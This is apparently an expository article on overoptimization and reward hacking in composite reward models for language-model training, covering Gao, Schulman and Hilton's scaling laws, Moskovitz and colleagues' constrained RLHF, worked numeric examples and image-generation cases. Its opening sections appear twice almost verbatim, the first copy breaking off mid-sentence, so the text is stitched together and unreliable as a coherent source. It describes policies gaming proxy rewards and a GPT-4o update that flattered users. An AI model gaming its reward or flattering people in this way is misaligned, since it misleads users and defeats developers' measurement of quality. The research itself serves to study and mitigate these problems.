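# Overoptimization of Individual Components in Composite Reward Models

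## Rewards made of several parts, and what overoptimizing one part means

A composite reward is a training signal for a language model that combines several scores, usually by adding them. These scores, called components, might measure helpfulness, harmlessness, the correctness of the final answer, or its length or format. Each is a proxy for something developers want but cannot measure directly. Most proxies work only over a limited range. For example, rewarding longer answers may improve a model that writes too little but make a wordy model worse. Researchers call it overoptimization when training raises a reward past the level at which further gains make the answers worse. In a composite reward, one component can be overoptimized while the others are still useful and the total keeps rising.

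### The training loop

Most of the experiments in this field grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and give any answer a numerical score. During reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training can run for thousands or even millions of batches, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the policy is heavily optimized against a single score.

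The number need not come from one network. A program can check a mathematical answer against a key, a rule can count words, and a second language model can tick off the criteria of a rubric. With components r₁, r₂ and so on, and a fixed weight w for each, the composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Developers usually add the component rewards together and train on the total, according to *GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards. This lets them retrain or replace one component without changing the others, and it gives them a finer measurement than a single verdict of "better" or "worse."

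Most RLHF set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For each answer, the penalty is a constant times log(π/π₀), where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The penalty is less common than it was, and Lambert notes that many training codebases for reasoning models switch it off.

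Two algorithms recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, reinforces the tokens that do better than the estimate, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't need the extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Think Twice* (2025) spells out this calculation for a composite reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward without any training. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

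### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Practitioners had often watched a policy get worse while its reward went up, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because that takes an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth, the "gold" score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models.

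The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves roughly like a distance from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β governs how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain lasts until about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly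 predicted the curve up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and fell more gently. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

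Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were always better among those the proxy was trained on, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the lengths in its training data, where that relation no longer holds. Random noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equaled the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting hard on it would select partly for noise, and each point of proxy reward would bring less than a point of true reward, but always some.

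Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning the reward on new prompts as well as training prompts, but the reward doesn't accurately measure the intended goal.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Researchers have found this rise and fall almost everywhere they have looked for it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models, including when they deliberately made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO),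 which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Some of their runs peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The effect also appears when true performance is measured without a learned model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and finds that best-of-n sampling still improves and then deteriorates as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, showed that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such sampling methods.

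The evidence that the curve has a peak is stronger than the evidence for its exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning, which contains a logarithm, fitted their data well, but a plain quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well.

I would not call the fall a law of nature for every training run either, though one survey comes close.

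## Rewards made of several parts, and what overoptimizing one part means

A composite reward is a training signal for a language model that combines several separate scores, usually by adding them up. The scores might measure helpfulness, harmlessness, the correctness of the final answer, and its length or format. Each score, or component, is a proxy for something developers want but cannot measure directly. Most proxies work only over a limited range. For example, rewarding longer answers may improve a terse model but make a wordy one worse. Researchers call it overoptimization when training raises a reward past the level at which further gains make the answers worse. In a composite reward, this can happen to one component while the others are still useful and the total keeps rising.

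### The training loop

Most experiments in this field grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and score any answer. During reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy at this stage, answers a stream of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches, so the policy is optimized heavily against a single score.

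The number need not come from one network. A program can check a mathematical answer against a key, a rule can count words, and a second language model can tick off the criteria of a rubric. With components r₁, r₂ and so on, and a fixed weight w for each, the composite reward is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

*GDPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards, reports that developers usually add up the component rewards and give the training algorithm the total. This lets them retrain or replace one component without changing the others, and it gives them a finer measurement than a single verdict of "better" or "worse".

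Most RLHF set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each answer, the penalty is a constant times log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the policy gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability under the starting model. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. The penalty is less common than it was, and Lambert notes that many training codebases for reasoning models switch it off.

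Two algorithms recur in the experiments. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains an extra network to estimate how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, reinforces the tokens that do better than the estimate, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) doesn't use the extra network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Think Twice* (2025) spells out this calculation for a composite reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Best-of-n sampling exploits a reward without any training. The model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

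### The curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured

Practitioners had often seen a policy get worse while its reward went up, but nobody had measured the effect carefully, because doing so takes an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy alone and scored the results with both models.

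The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which behaves roughly like a distance from the starting model, and found that two short formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines how quickly the proxy stops being a good guide. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly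 predicted the results when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β for the gold score, so they held up better under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. The KL penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty amounted to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

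Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length far beyond the lengths in that data, where the relation no longer holds. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy could slow the gold score's rise but could not reverse it. If the proxy equals the true score plus such noise, selecting hard on the proxy selects partly for noise, so each point of proxy reward brings less than a point of true reward, but always some.

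Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the reward, but the reward does not fully capture the intended goal.

### What later work confirmed and changed

The rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it with openly available models, including when a quarter of the preference labels were deliberately wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.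 Some of their runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The effect also appears when true quality is measured without a learned model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and finds that best-of-n sampling still improves and then deteriorates as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, showed that the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of such sampling methods.

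The evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in Gao's formula for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found that this formula fitted their data well, but that a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well.

The decline does not seem inevitable in training runs of ordinary length, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls it "a structural guarantee" of optimizing simplified objectives. The largest model that Rafailov and colleagues trained showed little or no decline under one of their three training objectives. Coste and colleagues prevented the decline in PPO by training five copies of the reward model from different random seeds and adding a small KL penalty. The policy's reward was either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a penalty for disagreement.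 With a single reward model, they needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model that the developer allows. Allowing a divergence beyond about log M therefore adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0 percent, so the results hardly distinguish the two, but they rule out growth as fast as √M. Over that five-hundredfold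 increase in data, √log M rises by only about 40 percent. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, without training a policy.

Retraining the reward model on fresh answers during the run is another partial remedy. If k rounds of equal length cover a total distance d, Gao's formula predicts an extra gold score of βd log k, so each further round adds less than the one before. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf and colleagues (2025) ran such rounds against a gold model and found that the improvement began to level off after three.

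A component's accuracy on a fixed test set is poor evidence of how far a policy can safely optimize it, which is a problem for developers choosing a reward model. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that two proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, then used their verdicts to train story-writing policies. Judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold model more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but the verdict-only judges produced better policies in seven of eight matched settings. Under one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating, on a chess-style scale, rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 that an untrained judge's policy had at the same step. The two kinds of judge were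 also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### Flawed components and valid ones that displace others

These experiments all optimized a single score or several copies of one. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies overoptimization in rewards made of different parts. It defines a reward's proxy point as the value beyond which raising the reward lowers the ground-truth score. The ground-truth score is whatever an experiment treats as true quality, whether human ratings, a gold model or held-out metrics.

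A component can pass its proxy point because it is a flawed measure. A reward model that has learned to favor confident prose will score confident nonsense highly, and past some level its score no longer tracks even the helpfulness it is supposed to measure. A component can also do harm while measuring exactly what it should. For example, a brevity score based on word count remains accurate when the policy shortens its answers by leaving out the working it needs to get them right, but correctness falls.

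*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a paper on language agents, gives a clear example of this displacement. Requiring concision taught the agent to explore too little on tasks that need a chain of several tool calls, where concision is the wrong behavior. The paper's explanation is that "whatever the signal omits, optimization trades away".

GRPO can produce displacement inside a single group of answers. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct answer can receive a negative advantage because of the other components in the reward. In a hypothetical example, correctness adds 1 to the reward and brevity adds up to 1. A long correct answer scores 1.0, a short correct answer 1.8, and a very short wrong answer 1.0. The average is 1.27, so the long correct answer and the wrong one get the same negative advantage, and training makes both less likely.

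The two problems can occur together in practice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made it validate nearly anything a user wrote, then withdrew it three days later. In May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Weakening the primary signal in this way is displacement, but a thumbs-up also becomes a doubtful measure of quality once answers begin to flatter the person giving it. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the intuition that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't confirm this.

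### A constructed example with two components

Simple arithmetic is enough to see how the easiest objective gets ahead. The following example is constructed, and its numbers come from no experiment. A policy can move a distance d₁ in one direction and d₂ in another. Each movement raises one component and leaves the other alone, and their costs in KL divergence simply add up:

- cost: d₁² + d₂² = KL
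- rewards: 3·d₁ for component 1 and 1·d₂ for component 2
- true quality: d₁(3 − d₁) + d₂(3 − d₂)

The quality formula is the sum of two terms, one per component, each following Gao's best-of-n curve with α = 3 and β = 1. Each term peaks at a distance of 1.5 and returns to zero at 3. The only difference between the components is that the same distance yields three times as much reward from component 1 as from component 2, which makes component 1 easier to raise.

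Training on the plain sum moves the policy along the line d₁ = 3d₂, because 3d₁ + d₂ is largest there for any given KL. At KL 10, the policy reaches d = (3, 1), where the reward is 10 and the quality is 2. All of that quality comes from component 2, because component 1's contribution has fallen back to zero.

Stopping sooner is better. Quality along this path peaks at 3.6, at d = (1.8, 0.6), but even there component 1 has overshot its best distance and component 2 is less than halfway to its own. No single stopping time suits both components, because component 1 reaches its best distance of 1.5 at KL 2.5, while component 2 would not reach the same distance until KL 22.5, when quality would be −4.5.

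| Training | d₁ | d₂ | KL | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, run to KL 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Plain sum, stopped at its best moment | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Both components held at a distance of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Weights 1:3, stopped at KL 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Weights 1:3, run to KL 10 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 10 | 8.9 | 3.4 |

The reward column gives the unweighted sum throughout. Holding both components at 1.5 yields the highest possible quality, 4.5. The total reward there is 6, the same as at the best point of the plain run, so a developer watching only the total could not tell the better policy from the worse.

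A KL penalty does not help here either. Subtracting a constant times KL from the sum changes how far the policy travels along the line, but not the line's direction. This matches Gao's finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping, but the limitation does more damage here because the direction is wrong.

Changing the weights corrects the direction. If component 2 counts three times as much as component 1, both add the same reward for the same distance, and the policy passes through the best point at KL 4.5. By KL 10, though, both components have overshot and quality has fallen to about 3.4. Even with the right weights, training has to stop at the right time, and choosing 1:3 required knowing in advance how easily each component can be increased.

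The example also favours fixed weights because both components go bad at the same rate. If the second quality term is d₂(3 − 2d₂) instead, the best mix starts at equal distances and moves towards two to one by the time quality peaks, at d = (1.5, 0.75). No fixed pair of weights is then right for the whole run. Moskovitz and colleagues similarly say that in real training the best weighting depends on how long the run will last.

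Both components in this example are flawed measures. The example shows displacement if the costs and rewards stay the same but true quality is the smaller of d₁ and d₂, so that an answer is only as good as its weaker side. Neither component is then misleading in itself. At KL 10, the plain sum gives d = (3, 1) and a quality of 1, while an equal split would give 2.24. Stopping early makes quality worse, because quality only rises along the path. The level at which component 1 starts to do harm now depends on the budget, whereas in the first version of the example it stayed at 1.5. It is 2.24 at KL 10 and 3.16 at KL 20, because a larger budget leaves more room for both components. A limit measured for a displacing component may therefore not carry over to a longer run.

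### Complications in real training

Real weights are harder to set than those in the example, because the algorithm can alter their effect. GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward within each group. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this tilts the advantage towards the components whose values vary most, so a component's influence on the policy depends on more than its configured weight. *GDPO* describes a related loss of information. Suppose two answers are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other answer earns one reward or both, so the update is the same in either case.

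Moskovitz and colleagues respond to these difficulties by letting the weights change during training, so that each component can reach its own limit and stay there. This requires knowing the limits. The example's biggest simplification is to assume that raising one component doesn't change the other. Real components are often correlated. For instance, a policy that learns to match a reference answer's wording will tend to match its intent as well. The limit a developer finds by training on one component alone may therefore be wrong when training on both. The relevant limit is the joint proxy point, the combination of component values at which the estimated ground-truth score is highest. Finding it takes data on how the components move together.

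## Finding the point at which each of two rewards stops helping

Moskovitz and colleagues gathered this kind of data in a small experiment on everyday conversation. Their paper was released in October 2023 and appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024. To their knowledge, it was the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. They measured how far each of two rewards could rise before a separate quality score fell, and whether that point changed when they considered both rewards together.

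### The dialogue task

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It generated the next line of a conversation from DailyDialog, a collection of conversation transcripts, given the preceding five lines. The data had about 35,000 lines for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

Two components scored each reply. METEOR compares the reply with the line that came next in the transcript (the reference) and scores it higher for shared words, synonyms and similar phrasing. The intent score comes from RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to sort lines into categories such as informing, asking and directing. A reply scores 1 if it falls into the same category as the reference and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means 48 percent of replies matched.

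The task and both scores came from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2022), which included a library of text metrics. The paper listed dialogue among the tasks where a policy does not easily exploit the reward, but its training normally included a KL penalty. The penalty mattered in another of its tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Without it, PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.60 to 0.84, while the text's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural it looks to GPT-2, rose from 34 to 42. Moskovitz and colleagues left the penalty out of their measurement runs, so a policy could keep optimizing a reward after it stopped helping.

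### A ground truth chosen for its peaks

In place of human ratings, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged six automatic metrics that neither reward used:

score = ½ × [(BLEU + SacreBLEU + ROUGE-2)/3 + (unique trigrams + distinct trigrams + longest reply)/3]

The first three are lexical metrics, which measure how many word sequences a reply shares with the reference. The other three are proxies for diversity: the number of three-word sequences that occur exactly once in the model's output, the number of different three-word sequences, and the length of the longest reply. Each metric is scaled so that 0 is the lowest value in any of the single-reward runs and 1 is the highest. A score of 0.65 therefore only gives a position within the range of these runs.

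The six metrics are less varied than they look. SacreBLEU is a standardized version of BLEU, and METEOR, one of the rewards, also measures overlap with the reference. All three diversity metrics tend to rise when the policy simply writes more.

Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose this score so that Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, would hold for both METEOR and intent. They were not trying to model human preferences. Because they picked a ground truth that has a peak, the peak's existence is not a discovery. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used a stand-in for human raters, but they trained their proxies to imitate it, and the later divergence was a finding.

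Given a ground-truth score that eventually falls as each reward increases, the experiment can still test whether a method finds the turning points and whether a policy held there scores better on that same ground truth. It can't show that readers would notice replies getting worse at a METEOR score of 0.23, or how often real reward components have such a turning point.

The sample replies show a gap between this score and human judgment. In one conversation, a speaker has just failed to get into New York University. The reply "What do you mean? Did something happen to you?" has a ground-truth score of 0.62, while a barely coherent reply about a place not being big enough "to be a professor" has 0.66. Single replies are weak evidence, since the diversity metrics are meant for whole collections of text, but I doubt many readers would also rank the second reply higher.

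Ramamurthy and colleagues compared automatic metrics with human ratings on five tasks, including DailyDialog. The metrics and ratings usually agreed on which models were better, provided the text was reasonably natural. On all five tasks, a model with further PPO training scored better on the metrics than one trained only on example answers, but people preferred the model without PPO on two of the tasks. Ramamurthy and colleagues suspected that PPO had exploited its reward in ways the metrics did not detect.

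### Training on one reward at a time

To find the separate proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 with PPO on METEOR alone and, in separate runs, on intent alone, using five random seeds for each. At intervals they recorded both component scores and the ground-truth score, then plotted the ground-truth score against the reward being optimized. In both cases the ground-truth score rose and then fell, and the proxy point is the reward value at which it peaked.

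The plotted averages for both rewards span a narrow range, from about 0.44 to 0.50 for intent and from about 0.18 to 0.23 for METEOR. The ground-truth score ranged from roughly 0.45 to 0.65 under intent training but only from about 0.56 to 0.66 under METEOR training. Both sets of runs began with the same model, so intent training seems to have lowered the score more after it peaked.

A peak in this average doesn't show what went wrong. If the lexical half of the ground-truth score falls while METEOR rises, METEOR is no longer a reliable measure even of overlap. If only the diversity half falls, METEOR may still measure overlap correctly while the policy raises its METEOR score by reducing variety. The first problem is a flawed component and the second is displacement, and they need different fixes. Plotting the two halves separately would help distinguish them.

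Reading off a peak also assumes that there is one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that an imperfect reward need not make quality rise and then fall. It describes the analysis by Khalaf and colleagues as allowing steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement, depending on the conditions. This limits the scope of their inevitability result. The simplest counterexample is a reward that equals true quality plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but the reward still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting more strongly for high reward does no harm.

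Quality can also stay flat while a reward climbs. The same paper cites Wahi (2026), where a changed prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by mimicking vocabulary, but the system didn't identify defects any more precisely. Because quality didn't fall, there is strictly no proxy point here. A developer who looked only for peaks in quality would set no limit on the reward, even though increasing it didn't improve quality.

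### How correlation moves the limits

Intent and METEOR tend to move together, so the peak on the intent plot is only the best point along one training path, and part of the rise or fall may be due to METEOR.

The constructed example from the previous section shows the size of the effect. True quality there was d₁(3 − d₁) + d₂(3 − d₂), which is highest when both distances are 1.5. Suppose that training on component 1 alone also raises d₂ by half as much. Quality along that path is 4.5d₁ − 1.25d₁², which peaks at d₁ = 1.8. Reversing the roles gives the same peak for d₂, so both separate limits are too high. If training on one component instead lowers the other by half as much, both limits are too low.

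| Effect on the other component | Separate limit for each | Quality with both held there |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by half as much | 1.8 | 4.32 |
| None | 1.5 | 4.50 |
| Falls by half as much | 0.6 | 2.88 |

Single-reward runs are more misleading when the two components conflict. If training on one component lowers the other's score, results get worse early in the run, and the developer blames the component in training for harm caused by the drop in the other.

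To find the joint proxy point, Moskovitz and colleagues pooled the measurements from the ten runs, each with an intent score, a METEOR score and a ground-truth score. They fitted a polynomial surface of degree 10 to these measurements by least squares to estimate the ground-truth score at every combination of the two rewards. A polynomial this flexible can rise sharply where there are no data to constrain it, so they estimated the density of the measurements and masked the surface where it was below 50 per square unit. If the density is scaled to total one, as is usual, measurements spread evenly over the plotted area would have a density of about 71. They called the masking "purely heuristic." They then took the highest unmasked point on a grid, and a standard numerical optimizer gave nearly the same answer.

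The highest point was at an intent score of about 0.48 and a METEOR score of about 0.23, which differed from the pair of separate peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues concluded that correlation between the components has a significant influence on their proxy points. The arithmetic above shows why this is plausible, but they didn't vary the correlation to see whether the points moved with it. The joint point could also differ from the separate peaks because the rewards affect quality jointly, or because the fitted surface is wrong. Training held at the joint point scored higher than training held at the separate points, which is better evidence for the joint point.

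Work on image generation suggests that correlations also depend on the prompts. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) assigns a separate reward to each concept in a prompt and measures how the rewards vary together across images. Negative correlations became more common as prompts grew more complex, and the paper argues that simply adding the rewards makes these trade-offs worse. A joint point that a developer finds on simple prompts may therefore be wrong for complex ones.

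### What the surface can and cannot reveal

The maximum of the surface is a prediction because, as Moskovitz and colleagues note, none of the runs reached that point. Every run trained on one reward or the other, so the measurements cluster around two paths, and the polynomial fills in the space between them.

More measurements along those paths would not fix this. In the constructed example, suppose that each single-reward run moves only its own component, and add a term c·d₁d₂ to true quality to represent the two components helping or hindering each other. One of the distances is always zero in these runs, so the new term is zero too, and the data are the same for every c. But the joint optimum is at 3/(2 − c) for each component, which is 1.2 if c is −0.5 and 2 if c is 0.5. Distinguishing these cases requires a run that raises both components.

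A degree-10 polynomial in two components has 66 coefficients, which leaves a lot of room for this kind of ambiguity. If the two training paths were straight lines from a common starting point, even perfect measurements along them would fix only 21 combinations of those coefficients and leave 45 free. Real paths bend, and the five seeds spread out around them, so the experiment's data contain somewhat more information, though some of the extra is noise.

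Moskovitz and colleagues checked how many measurements the fit needs. The default was 20 per run, or 200 points over ten runs. They repeated the fit with 10 and then 5 per run, and the surface kept its basic structure, with the highest point still in the region where both rewards are high. This suggests that each path can be sampled less often, but it doesn't test the gap between the paths. With 5 per run there are only 50 points for 66 coefficients, so infinitely many surfaces fit the data equally well, and the result depends on which one the software selects.

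The fitted surface also has at least one lower peak. A search for the limits that uses only one training run ended at a lower peak in one case. A degree-10 polynomial can easily produce extra bumps, so a developer can't assume that every peak reflects something real.

Moskovitz and colleagues built the surface from only the single-reward runs, although they also had runs that rewarded both components at once. They trained these mixed runs with ten different combinations of METEOR and intent weights to choose fixed weights for ordinary PPO. Measurements from the mixed runs should fall partly between the two single-reward paths. The mixed runs had a KL penalty and probably stayed closer to the starting model, but they would have been a useful check on the surface's predictions.

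The method gets much harder to use as components are added. A full degree-10 polynomial has 286 coefficients for three components and 3,003 for five. Running five seeds for each of five components, with 20 measurements per run, would yield 500 data points. Getting one measurement per coefficient would take about 150 runs, and each run in the dialogue experiment took 8 to 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If all the runs trained on single rewards, most of the coefficients would still be undetermined.

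A simpler surface, such as a quadratic, would be easier to justify because a developer could check its predictions with a realistic amount of data. A quadratic has 6 coefficients for two components and 21 for five, and it can represent a single peak. It would miss more complicated shapes and would still need some runs that train on several rewards together.

Human ratings would make the measurements expensive too. If each measurement used 100 replies and three raters per reply (the number Ramamurthy and colleagues used), the 200 points behind the DailyDialog surface would require 60,000 ratings, and the reduced version with 50 points 15,000.

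### When a second reward delays the damage

Image generators show how adding a second reward can affect the point at which the first stops helping. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that each reward in this field usually captures a single aspect of an image, such as its visual appeal or its match to the prompt, and argues that this leaves the reward open to exploitation.

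In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on GenEval, which checks whether an image meets requirements such as the right number of objects or the right color. With GenEval alone, the model often produced the requested objects but simplified the composition and left out the background, and this could begin very early in training. GenEval still measured what it was designed to measure, but the model met its requirements by giving up qualities it doesn't check, so this is closer to displacement than to a broken measure.

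Liang and colleagues then added HPS, a reward model trained on people's preferences between images. The image generator kept the requested objects and produced richer scenes. They report that the second reward made the exploitation milder and delayed it, but shortcuts could still take over if training went on long enough, so they still recommend early stopping. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly notes that early stopping ends training before the images collapse but leaves the causes of the exploitation in place.

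HPS also has weaknesses. Liang and colleagues found that models trained on human-preference rewards often reuse a few styles, colors and visual templates. Adding such a reward can therefore protect against one shortcut while encouraging another.

The evidence for the delay is a set of example images, with no measured curve showing when exploitation begins. Some of the delay may come from slower progress on GenEval, since a model that has made less progress has had less opportunity to exploit that reward. In a related experiment with three rewards, only a third of the prompts came from the GenEval set. After 300 training iterations, the larger model's GenEval score was 0.924, compared with 0.976 when it trained on GenEval alone. With GRPO the difference was larger, 0.771 against 0.962.

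Liang and colleagues addressed this problem for the KL penalty by comparing runs with and without it at similar reward levels. They found similar exploitation in both and concluded that the penalty mainly changes how long the process takes. The same comparison would be informative for HPS. If images at the same GenEval score have fuller backgrounds when HPS is part of the reward, HPS has raised the score at which GenEval starts to do harm. If the images look the same, HPS has only slowed the model's approach to that score.

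## Training that holds each reward at its useful limit

An estimate of the joint proxy point gives a developer a target for each component, but a weighted sum still rewards increases beyond that target as long as the component's weight is positive. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore used the targets as thresholds and let the weights change during training, according to how far each component was from its threshold. They tested four versions of this idea on the dialogue task. The most literal one, which maximizes the rewards but caps each at its threshold, did worse than two versions designed to keep the model close to its starting point.

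### From thresholds to weights

The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. A policy's value, v, is the total reward it earns on average. The constrained version has one main reward and several others, each with a threshold θ:

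maximize v₀ subject to v₁ ≥ θ₁, …, vₙ ≥ θₙ

Here v₀ is the value of the main reward. A developer can reverse the inequality sign to set a maximum, or replace it with an equals sign to set an exact target.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraints into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L = v₀ + µ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + … + µₙ(vₙ − θₙ)

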